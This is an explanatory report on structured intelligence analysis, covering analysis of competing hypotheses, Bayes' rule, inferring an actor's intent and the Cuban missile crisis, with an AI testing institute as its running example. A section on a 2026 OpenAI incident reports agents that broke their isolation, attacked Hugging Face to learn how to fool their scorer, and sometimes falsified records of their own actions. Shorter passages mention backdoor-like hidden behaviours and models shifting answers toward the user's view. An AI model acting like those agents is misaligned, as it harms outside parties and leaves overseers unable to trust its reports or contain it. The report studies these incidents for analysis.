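ACH has eight steps, and the first is to list the hypotheses, preferably in a group whose members have different backgrounds. The group collects every possibility before judging any. It should then discard only *disproved* hypotheses, which have positive evidence against them, and keep *unproven* ones, which merely have no evidence for them. This matters most for deception, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence, and an analyst who drops the idea for lack of evidence will not look for any.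 More than seven hypotheses are hard to manage, so a group with a longer list may have to combine some for the first pass.

In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence, including things that have not happened and the analyst's own assumptions about the actor's goals and habits, which often decide the outcome. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what should be visible if it were true. A developer planning a delay, for example, would probably have warned its marketing partners by now. If the analyst doesn't see an expected event, the next question is whether it hasn't happened, nobody could normally observe it, the actor is hiding it, or nobody has looked.

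The third step is to build a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Suppose the institute has three pieces of evidence: the developer's chief executive has said publicly that safety comes first, the company has signed a contract with launch customers, and it has enlarged its evaluation team. The analyst takes one item at a time and marks it as consistent (+) or inconsistent (−) with each course of action.

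| Evidence | A. Delay | B. Vetted customers only | C. Release to all, threshold revised | D. Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement that safety comes first | + | + | + | + |
| Signed contract with launch customers | − | + | + | − |
| Larger evaluation team | + | + | − | + |
| **Items against** | **1** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

The contract counts against A and D because both leave the launch customers with nothing on launch day. The larger team counts against C because a company that plans to move the pass mark needs fewer people to test against it. The public statement fits every course of action, since executives would say the same thing whatever they intended.

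Working across the rows like this is the part of the method that differs most from ordinary practice, and it is how the analyst finds *diagnostic evidence*, which is more probable under some hypotheses than under others. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter of the book that teaches the method, illustrates this with an invented matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement is consistent with every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if he is planning to retaliate.

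In the fourth step, the analyst refines the matrix, rewords or adds hypotheses where necessary, and moves items with no diagnostic value to a separate record. Here the analyst removes the public statement because every total stays the same without it, although an analyst who expected a delay would probably have quoted it first.

The analyst waits until the fifth step to read down the columns and compare the hypotheses. He tries to disprove them and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, in this case B, which has none. He does not choose the one with the most evidence for it, because it is easy to find many facts that fit almost any reasonable hypothesis.

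The sixth step is to ask how the result would change if a key item were wrong. Here the result depends heavily on a single document, the contract. Without the contract's row, A, B and D are tied. If the company signed it before the test, when everyone expected the model to pass, it shows what the company wanted then but is much weaker evidence of what it will do now. Finding out the date of the contract would therefore be more useful to the institute than collecting another ten public statements.

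In the last two steps, the analyst reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, not just the leading one, and names the future events that would show things taking a different course. Those events are the indicators a military staff would look for in its own last step.

However, the matrix leaves out course E, releasing a weakened model to the public and keeping the full model for employees. E is consistent with the contract if the customers will accept the weakened version, and with the larger team, since somebody has to check that the weakening worked. So none of the evidence counts against E either, and B alone survived only because the analyst omitted E. Filling in the cells more carefully would not have revealed the omission.

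When no evidence distinguishes two hypotheses, Heuer suggests considering whether to merge them. Merging B and E would be a mistake, because the institute would have to test a different model in each case. The institute should instead look for evidence that distinguishes them, such as whether the company has started screening applicants or whether the contract promises the full model.

### Where counting departs from Bayes' rule

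Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change a probability. Each hypothesis's probability after the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Counting inconsistencies is a rough substitute that can give a different answer in several situations.

Items of evidence differ in strength, but the matrix counts every minus equally. Suppose that 40% of developers planning C would enlarge their evaluation teams anyway, but only 5% of developers planning A, a delay, would sign a launch contract. A and C have one minus each, so the matrix ties them. But if they started out equally likely, and each fits its remaining item equally well, C should now be eight times as probable as A. A course with two weak items against it can even be more likely than a course with one strong item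 against it.

The plus signs also hide how much more probable an item is under one explanation than another. A larger evaluation team is consistent with both A and D, but a company that is repairing and retesting its model needs evaluators more than one that has cancelled its launch. If the larger team is twice as probable under A, it should double the odds of A against D. Instead, the matrix gives both explanations a plus, which the analyst then ignores.

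The count also leaves out how likely each course was at the start. If developers nearly always delayed after a failed test, one mild inconsistency shouldn't put A behind B. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), who tested ACH on working analysts, point out that it will diverge from Bayes' rule when the starting probabilities are far from equal. An analyst could enter the industry's track record as a row in the matrix, but it would then count for the same single mark as a rumour.

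Dependent items cause double counting. Suppose three newspapers report the launch contract, all based on the same press release. An analyst who gives each report its own row adds three minuses to A and three to D, although the institute has learned only one thing. Under Bayes' rule, the second and third reports would add almost nothing, because once the press release exists, other papers are likely to repeat it whatever the company plans. Connections between items are harder to notice in ACH because the analyst judges each row separately.

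Evidence can also be planted, so the analysis should estimate how probable it is that the institute would *see* an item if the hypothesis were true, including the chance that the actor staged it. A developer that planned to revise its threshold quietly might announce a larger evaluation team to look careful. If that is at all likely, the team is weak evidence against C. The contract is harder to fake because the customers would have to go along with it.

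Heuer acknowledges that ranking hypotheses by their minuses is rough, and suggests that analysts can add scales for how important each item is and how easily somebody could have faked it. They can also replace the mark in each cell with the probability of the item if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, so an analyst who also started from sensible prior probabilities and allowed for dependence between items would be applying Bayes' rule instead of counting minuses.

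But he also says that the conclusion should rest on the analyst's judgment rather than on the matrix. In his view, if the analyst disagrees with the result, an important factor must be missing and should be added. This advice is reasonable when the analyst has made an honest mistake, but it also lets an analyst with a favourite hypothesis justify adding rows until the matrix supports it, which ACH is supposed to prevent.

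### Whether the techniques improve judgement

For a long time, hardly anyone tested whether structured techniques improved analysis. RAND researchers found in 2016 that US intelligence agencies were strongly promoting the techniques but had made little effort to evaluate them.

Early experiments gave mixed results. Folker (2000) found that analysts who used a structured method did better in one of his two experiments. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants worked on a complex analytic problem, which was meant to be more realistic than the usual abstract puzzles with a few items of evidence. ACH reduced the bias, but only among participants who weren't professional analysts.

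In the most informative experiment, researchers randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work as they liked without training. All the analysts then judged the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes, using information about how common each tribe was and what its members were like. The task was artificial, but it allowed the researchers to calculate the correct probabilities and measure how far off each analyst was.

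*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were better than untrained analysts at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The ACH group's probabilities were also less coherent, meaning they more often broke rules such as the one that probabilities covering every possible outcome, without overlap, must add up to 100%.

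The researchers did improve the analysts' accuracy afterwards, using arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly, then combined the judgements of different analysts. Together these steps cut the average error by 61%. Neither step required the analysts to think differently or anyone to know the right answer in advance.

Dhami and colleagues looked at the written notes from the same experiment to see how the analysts had reasoned. Those trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. The ACH group was also less likely to use the information about how common each tribe was, as one would expect from a method with no obvious place for starting probabilities. Since both papers describe one experiment, they should count as one piece of evidence in the case against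 ACH.

A defender could reasonably object that ACH was never meant for a problem with exact frequencies. Analysts at work have contradictory reports and suspicious sources, and a method that makes them consider alternatives might help more with those. The method also isn't entirely to blame if its users skip steps. However, the analysts tested had just been trained and had no deadline from a minister, so people seem unlikely to follow the steps more faithfully at work.

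In a 2019 article, Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario, a task closer to real work. She found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor *serial position effects*, in which people give evidence more or less weight depending on when they receive it. She defends small samples by noting that several published experiments on these biases had fewer than 50 participants, and that this doesn't by itself mean they had too little statistical power. But a small experiment can easily miss a modest benefit, so sample size matters more when a researcher finds no effect.

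Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, reviewed 63 finished intelligence products and found that those using structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than the others. This is encouraging, but it is a pilot study without random assignment, and analysts may choose structured techniques for questions that are already open-ended. A report that covers more outcomes can also still give the wrong one the highest probability.

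There is some reason to think that structured techniques widen the range of possibilities analysts consider, but little reason to think that ACH makes their probabilities more accurate. This suggests that the institute use the matrix's rows but not its totals. The rows can show that the public statement is useless as evidence and that the date of the contract is worth checking by phone. To rank the courses of action, the institute would probably do better to have several analysts separately estimate the probability of every course, correct any set that doesn't add up to 100%, and average them.

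Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini and colleagues made a more theoretical criticism in a 2018 paper. They argue that the techniques treat each bias as if it had only one direction. A technique meant to reduce an analyst's overconfidence can leave him underconfident, and the agencies had no reliable way of measuring when this happened. At the institute, an analyst who tries to disprove B might end up giving every course about the same probability when the evidence favours B.

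They also doubt that breaking a problem into parts makes judgement more consistent. The small matrix above has twelve cells, and each is a separate judgement that the same analyst might make differently next week. The errors could cancel out or they could accumulate, and Chang and colleagues complain that nobody had tested which. (David Mandel co-wrote both papers on the 50 analysts and supervised this work as well, so quite a lot of the criticism comes from one circle of researchers.)

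Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that even if structured techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they make reasoning more transparent and leave a record that other people can review, compare and revise. He gives the example of the UK Cabinet Office, which formally reviews intelligence products. Analysts need feedback to improve, and a reviewer can give much better feedback if he can see why they reached a conclusion. If the developer chose E, a reviewer could see from the institute's matrix that nobody had considered it. If the institute had written only a paragraph saying that a vetted release was likely, he would have to guess whether anyone had considered E.

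This is probably the best argument for ACH, but it has two weaknesses. Artner and colleagues found that some products didn't make the key assumptions and logic behind the technique transparent, so using a technique doesn't guarantee a useful record. Analysts can also leave a record without a matrix, by writing down a probability for each course of action and their main reasons for it, and that record is easier to score later. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want the agencies to bring structured techniques and forecasting closer together, so that the techniques feed into forecasts. Gustafson also claims that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement. That would matter a great deal if true, but experiments on ordinary accuracy can't test it.

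### Giving the techniques to language models

Filling in a matrix is tedious, and analysts skip steps. The work so far suggests that language models can do some of the steps well, but not all of them. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes an evaluation of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the standards that US intelligence agencies use to rate written analysis, with human analysts for comparison. The models got their highest ratings for considering alternatives, explaining implications and arguing clearly. They had trouble describing the quality of their sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts, assumptions and judgements.

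A model with those strengths could help fill the top row of a matrix and might well have suggested E. The weaknesses are more serious, because the sixth step is mostly checking how good each source is and which "facts" are really assumptions. A clear and confident argument built on a badly sourced contract would be worse than no argument. These products change quickly, so the ratings may already be out of date.

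*Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models generate hypotheses, gives them written instructions, called skills, for several techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an assumptions check, brainstorming and building a chronology. It compares these with a baseline in which the model reads the material once and produces its hypotheses directly. This is the right baseline because a technique should improve on what the model would do without it. But the benchmark uses ACH to generate hypotheses, whereas Heuer separated generating hypotheses from evaluating them. The ACH skill also has the model mark each item of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable, so a model that follows it will treat strong and weak items alike, just as a person would.

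Models' answers can also shift toward the user's view. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models on data analysis and found that those most likely to reach the correct conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change it when the request favoured a particular answer. If an analyst says he expects a delay and asks for a matrix, he may therefore get one that supports his expectation, with a justification for every cell. It is better not to tell the model which course anyone favours. The analyst can also run the same evidence twice, hinting at a delay the first time and at a full release the second, and distrust any cell that changes.

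*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that writing with AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretations, which is the opposite of what devil's advocacy and red teaming are for. Models got high ratings for considering alternatives, but a model can produce a good list of alternatives and still give much the same list to everyone who asks. If every analyst at the institute starts from that list, they will all miss the same courses of action, and averaging their estimates won't add the missing ones. Each analyst should therefore write his own list before looking at the model's.

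## Inferring what an actor wants

Most of the marks in the testing institute's matrix depend on a guess about what the developer wants. The signed contract, for example, counts against a delay only if the company cares about its launch customers. Some intelligence officers have tried to avoid such guesses by estimating only what an opponent can do.

### Capability or intention

The case for relying on capabilities is that intentions are hidden and can change quickly. A commander who has prepared for everything the enemy can do is safe even if the enemy changes his mind.

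An actor may not have formed an intention yet. Kent ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which drafted the government's main intelligence forecasts. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), he separated facts that somebody knows, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from questions that nobody can answer because nobody has made the decision yet. He suggested asking people about their plans for next year's holiday, writing down the answers, and asking again a year later.

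Some scholars are more sceptical still. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. *Intentions in Great Power Politics* makes a similar case from history, finding that even in periods of supposed trust, such as the British–American rapprochement of 1895 to 1906, each side was acutely uncertain about the other's intentions.

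But an analyst can't rank courses of action from a list of capabilities alone. The developer with the failed test could take any of its five courses, so knowing what it can do doesn't help the institute decide where to send its one testing team. Kent also objected to "worst case" estimates, which assume that an opponent may do everything he can, regardless of the effect on his larger aims. He thought readers would either tire of false alarms and ignore the real one, or become frightened and choose a drastically wrong policy. The sceptics give good reasons for low confidence, but an analyst can rank two courses just by judging that one is somewhat more probable than the other.

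The CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* recommends that an estimate end with the enemy's capabilities and, where the information is good enough, the relative probability that he will use each one. This is a sensible compromise in an old dispute inside American intelligence. The Nautilus Institute's *Political and Military Intention Estimation* describes a 1980 study by Frank Stech, who wanted analysts to separate intentions from motivations, goals and capabilities. The developer's motivation might be fear of losing customers, its goal a launch in June, and its intention a decision to revise the threshold. An analyst could be sure that the developer fears losing customers without knowing anything about its decision on the threshold.

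A recent argument in the online discussion of AI risk is that threat assessments of AI systems should leave out intent and rest on what the systems can do, because an AI system's intent varies with context and is too ambiguous to assess. Researchers have also trained models with hidden behaviours that survived safety training and appeared only under particular conditions.

Capability is a good basis for ranking danger, since the possible damage depends mostly on it, but it is much less useful for ranking likelihood. A model may answer millions of questions harmlessly and then break out of a test without any change in its capabilities. To predict when it will do one or the other, an analyst needs some account of what its behaviour is directed at. Saying that an AI agent "wants" an outcome can simply mean that its behaviour tends towards that outcome and changes when another route to it opens.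 This definition leaves open whether the agent has any experiences.

### One delay, many explanations

Suppose the developer postpones its launch by a month and doesn't explain why. The act depends on the company's aims (G), its beliefs (B) and its decision procedure (D), so it can be written as

act = D(G, B).

The institute sees only the act, and has to work out three unknowns from it. At least three ordinary explanations fit.

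| Explanation | Aim | Belief | Decision procedure | What would end the delay early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Avoid a harmful release | The model is dangerous as it stands | The safety team can block a launch | The model passes a new test |
| Technical fault | Launch as soon as possible | The servers would crash under the load | Engineers postpone anything that doesn't run | Engineers repair the servers |
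| Commercial motive | Sell as many subscriptions as possible | A launch at next month's trade fair would get more attention | The marketing team picks the date | A rival launches first |

More observation can separate these explanations, because they predict different behaviour in other circumstances. If a rival launches and the developer still waits, the commercial explanation becomes less likely. This might suggest that an analyst who watched for long enough would find the true aim.

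However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is false unless the analyst makes further assumptions. They describe an actor's aims by a reward function R, which gives a value to every action in every situation. Everything that turns aims into conduct, including false beliefs and biases, goes into a "planner", p. The result is a policy, π, which states what the actor does in every situation:

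p(R) = π.

Even if the observer knows the policy π perfectly, the reward function R could be anything, because for any π and R, some planner produces π when given R. One such planner ignores R and always produces π.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. They found that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here, because some absurd ones are about as simple as any can be. One is that the actor has no aims and just happens to follow the policy π, and another is that its only aim is to do exactly what it does.

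Reversing an explanation doesn't make it much more complicated either. Let −R be the opposite of the actor's real aims, and let −p be a planner that does the opposite of what p would do with any given aims. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

because the two reversals cancel out, and two minus signs hardly lengthen a program. So a cautious company that competently picks the safest option behaves exactly like a reckless company that tries to pick the most dangerous one and always gets it wrong. Nobody believes the second story, but the company's conduct cannot rule it out.

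Their argument holds only for programming languages that can express these reversals briefly, and their claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. Still, they seem right that people rule out absurd explanations by making what they call *normative assumptions* about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's motives because they share these assumptions, but they don't always share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

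The result matters less for threat assessment than for the problem it came from, which was how a machine could learn what people want and then provide it. A machine that mistook someone's aims for their opposite would do terrible harm. An analyst who knew a developer's policy in every situation could predict its next move perfectly without knowing its aims. But the institute has seen only a handful of the developer's acts, mostly in easy circumstances, and uses its supposed aims to fill in the rest. A mistake about those aims will therefore show up when the developer faces something new. It can also show up when the developer becomes more competent, since a reckless company whose mistakes have kept it safe would be dangerous if it hired better managers.

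### Evidence that narrows the choice

The most useful acts for inferring an actor's aims are those that would require a large sacrifice from an actor with different aims. International relations scholars call these *costly signals* and contrast them with *cheap talk*, which is about equally easy to produce whatever the speaker intends.

Giving up revenue can be much stronger evidence that a developer is cautious than a public statement about safety. Suppose 90% of cautious developers would say publicly that safety comes first, and so would 85% of developers who care mainly about revenue. By Bayes' rule, the statement multiplies the odds that a developer is cautious by only about 1.06. Now suppose 60% of the cautious developers would give up a month's revenue from a model that was ready to sell, but only 10% of the others would. Seeing a developer do this multiplies the odds by six.

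A delay suggests caution only if the product was ready to sell. A company whose servers don't work loses little by waiting, because it couldn't have launched anyway, yet its delay looks like a sacrifice made out of caution. Before the institute counts a delay in a company's favour, it should find out whether the company could have launched on time.

An actor's choices under pressure are better evidence of what it wants than its choices in easy times. As long as caution is good for business, a cautious company and a greedy one will do the same things. They start to differ when a rival launches a product or money runs short. An unbroken record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the company has never had to give up anything to maintain it.

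Internal documents can be more direct evidence of the company's beliefs than its actions are. If an employee wrote in a memo that the servers will crash, the institute could learn in a minute what it might otherwise spend weeks inferring. But employees may write memos to impress managers or to protect themselves in case lawyers read them later, and a memo may argue for a position that the company rejected. Documents also can't reveal a decision that the company hasn't made yet.

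The institute can also ask what the decision-makers would personally gain or lose. If the head of product gets a bonus for launching in June, and the head of safety would take the blame for an accident, the outcome may depend on which of them can overrule the other. Incentives like these are hard to fake, but people don't always act on them.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba

By September 1962 the Soviet Union was rapidly increasing its arms shipments to Cuba, and American intelligence had to judge their purpose. The United States Intelligence Board's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), approved on 19 September, concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to stop the United States from overthrowing Fidel Castro's communist government. It said that installing medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles there would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage but would be "incompatible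 with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

In an article defending the estimate, Kent explains how his staff reached this conclusion. They had no direct evidence of missiles, so they looked at how Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises and found that the leaders had been careful. They also knew that a communist government in Cuba outraged Americans, and assumed that the Soviets knew this too. It seemed to follow that the Soviets wouldn't take so large a risk, "and in Cuba of all places".

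The estimators were broadly right about the Soviet aim in Cuba. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007), a critique of Kent's article in the CIA's journal, draws on later historical work to show that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was very worried about losing Cuba to an American invasion. The missiles' wider strategic value seems to have been a secondary motive. But the estimators thought a missile base might provoke an American attack, while Khrushchev believed that working missiles would prevent one. Given that belief, he had a good reason to send missiles to protect Castro. Kent concedes that his staff never considered this reasoning, although they had already concluded that the Soviets were using weapons to deter an invasion.

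The estimate failed because of a mistaken assumption about what Soviet leaders believed. The earlier crises showed how they behaved when they thought a move was too dangerous, but not which moves they would think too dangerous. Smith points out that nobody seems to have checked the assumption that Moscow understood how Americans felt about Cuba. If someone had, he suggests, Washington might have explicitly told the Soviets how Americans felt.

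Kent replies that his office had been right in hundreds of other cases, and that no method can predict when an opponent is about to make a dramatic mistake. He also argues that the evidence arrived too late. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought at most two or three of them should have changed anyone's mind, and none had arrived by 19 September. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) dates the first credible report to 21 September, two days after the board approved the estimate.

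Kent's defence of the probability is reasonable. One failure doesn't show that a forecast was foolish, because unlikely events sometimes happen. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had argued since August that the missiles would come, but being right once doesn't show that his reasoning was better. Kent's defence works less well for the estimate as a whole. His staff had thought of the missiles and knew how valuable they would be to the Soviets. If they had also ranked the possible Soviet moves by danger, as a military staff would, readers would have had a reason to keep looking for missiles, however unlikely they seemed.

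### Mirror-imaging, deception and divided organisations

*Mirror-imaging* means assuming that other people see the world as you do. Kent called seeing through the other man's eyes the first rule of estimating, and thought it so obvious that he compared critics who recommended it to people who tell pastry cooks about wheat flour. But according to Smith, Kent's staff still made this mistake, imagining the Soviet leader as essentially a Western decision-maker who spoke Russian and understood American public opinion.

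Role-playing the opponent doesn't always help either. Kent describes an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff, including some former Communists. The team had learned how a Communist should think, but it needed to know how a few particular men thought. It produced perfect Marxist solutions to Soviet problems that, in Kent's view, no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

A more promising approach is to find out what those men were told. Kent wondered whether Moscow ignored accurate reports from its ambassador in Washington because it trusted secrets from spies more. He couldn't prove this, but it was a good question. The institute could similarly ask whether the developer's chief executive sees the full result of the failed test or a summary that calls it a minor issue.

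Deception makes intent harder to infer because an actor that knows which signs the analyst watches can fake some of them. Heitchue (2022) describes how the Soviets hid the destination of the Cuban operation even from their own units, some of which sailed with winter clothing. Yet they didn't camouflage the missile sites, which they knew American spy planes could photograph.

Soviet leaders wanted to keep the missiles in Cuba secret, but the units building the sites didn't camouflage them. Heitchue attributes this to standard procedure. The units didn't camouflage missile sites at home, and nobody gave much thought to doing it in Cuba. An analyst who thought of the Soviet Union as a single mind might have concluded that it wanted the Americans to see the missiles.

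A company can be just as inconsistent. The developer's managers might sincerely promise a delay while an engineer, following an old schedule, gives launch customers access to the model. The institute should ask who has to agree to each course of action and who could start it alone. But if an analyst can blame any surprise on a faction, no surprise will count against his theory. Kent himself suggested that an "aberrant faction" of the Soviet leadership had briefly got its way. An analyst who wants to use factions in his explanations should name them, and say what each would do, before the company acts.

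### The signals people notice

Even good signals of intent help only if someone pays attention to them. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses archives to study how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions in three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, the Reagan administration's view of it at the end of the Cold War, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

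Some theories predict that observers will judge an adversary's intentions mainly by its military capabilities, and others predict that they will rely mainly on its behaviour. Yarhi-Milo found that a theory of *selective attention* fitted the cases better. Leaders often relied on vivid, personal information and on what they already believed about the adversary, and they sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services concentrated on whatever they had the expertise to measure. According to *US Decision Makers’ Perceptions of Soviet Intentions*, a chapter of her book, most American estimates from 1977 to 1980 dealt with current and future Soviet strategic forces, and political intentions played only a small part in them.

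Three cases, all about great powers, can't establish a general law. They also show which signals people used, but not whether other signals would have led to better judgements. Still, people judging AI developers could follow the same pattern. A minister who has had a frank conversation with a chief executive may trust his impression of her more than her company's record. A testing institute may judge the company by its models' scores because the institute produces those scores. One possible remedy is to write down, before meeting anyone, which observations would change the assessment and by how much.

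### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on a very large number of AI agents. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data from a program by using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

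OpenAI (2026) described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but this doesn't explain what the agents were trying to achieve. The obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she expected to find this when she joined the outside investigation.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators had much better evidence about motive than Kent ever had. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

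From this they concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn about the scorer, the automatic system that would mark their work. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The group had already found another way to work out the answers, so it didn't need the attack to get them. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had used the wrong method. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

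That belief was false. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer didn't read the transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. As in Cuba, an observer who assumed the actors knew the facts would have found the attack very hard to explain. Given what the agents believed, the attack was a plausible way to pursue the familiar aim of passing the test.

To see how common this motive was, the investigators looked at 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined. AI tools labelled the reasons for joining in each agent's transcript, and an agent could have several.

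| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the tools labeled it as the scorer for about 60% of agents and as solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the records of earlier attempts in order to learn about the scorer. They didn't have time to check the labels in detail. The tools also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

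The transcripts might be unreliable. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some records of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge they could have missed subtler ones. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain its behaviour. It is still much closer to private notes than to a public statement, and the agents showed little interest in tampering with it.

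The conclusion about the scorer is therefore fairly strong as an account of what many agents were looking for. It doesn't depend only on the labels, since it also explains why agents carried on when they could already work out the answers. The exact percentages are much less certain. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

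Accounts also differ on whom the agents were trying to deceive. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports security researcher Krystal Jackson's view that the agents sought to deceive human monitors. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often thought about fooling the scorer and getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. The same falsified record could serve either purpose, so judging which one the agents had in mind depends heavily on their written reasoning.

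Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. This is weaker evidence of a wish to help if the agent had little to lose, and many of them believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. One reasoned that its own chances were perhaps "already near zero". Others mentioned a duty to obey the group, and one OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings. The investigators saw a good deal of altruism towards other agents and may be right, but obedience or a habit from training would also explain some of these acts.

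The agents also differed in what they wanted, so it would be a mistake to ask what "the swarm" wanted. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another stopped a colleague from emailing a dataset's owner because it considered the email manipulative. By cooperating, though, the agents could do things that probably none of them could have done alone. A capability test on a single agent would have missed this, so even an analyst who prefers to rely on capability needs to know how inclined the agents are to work together.

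AI agents are much easier to study than Soviet leaders in one respect, because researchers can run them again. They could tell the agents truthfully how the scorer works, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the attack still happens. If it stops, the false belief was probably essential, and if it continues, something else is driving the behaviour. The investigators couldn't do this because they had no access to the main model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

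The result would affect what an analyst expects next. If the agents were mainly trying to satisfy a scorer, clear scoring rules and solvable tasks should make a repeat less likely. If they were mainly inclined to help each other, something similar could happen wherever many agents can communicate, even with no test to pass. Until somebody runs the experiment, an analyst should keep considering both possibilities.

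## Ranking by likelihood and revising the ranking

An analyst who is fairly sure what the developer wants still has to judge how likely each course is. Suppose, for illustration, that the testing institute gives the four original courses probabilities of 0.30 for A (delay), 0.40 for B (release to vetted customers), 0.20 for C (release to everyone with a revised threshold) and 0.10 for D (internal use only). In the U.S. Army's numbering, the order would be B, A, C, D.

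B ranks first, but the chance that the developer does something else is 0.60. A reader who sees only the ranking could easily take "most likely" to mean "likely". The ranking would be the same if B had a probability of 0.94 and the others had 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the institute could then reasonably spend nearly all its testing time on B. With the original figures, a plan that works only for B would probably fail.

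The order also depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities. If she splits B into release to vetted companies and release to vetted researchers, at 0.20 each, A becomes the most likely course, although nothing about the developer has changed. If she merges B and C into "let outsiders use the full model", the merged course ranks first at 0.60. Readers can add up the probabilities under a different grouping, which they can't do if they have only the ranks.

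### Words for odds

Many analysts prefer to express likelihood in words rather than numbers, but readers can badly misinterpret the words. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They thought it had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as encouragement, although Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, later said they had expected readers to take it to mean "not too good".

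The CIA's estimators had already run into the same problem. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a March 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the head of the State Department's policy planning staff had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

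Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table in which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the careful distinctions. Kent gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate.

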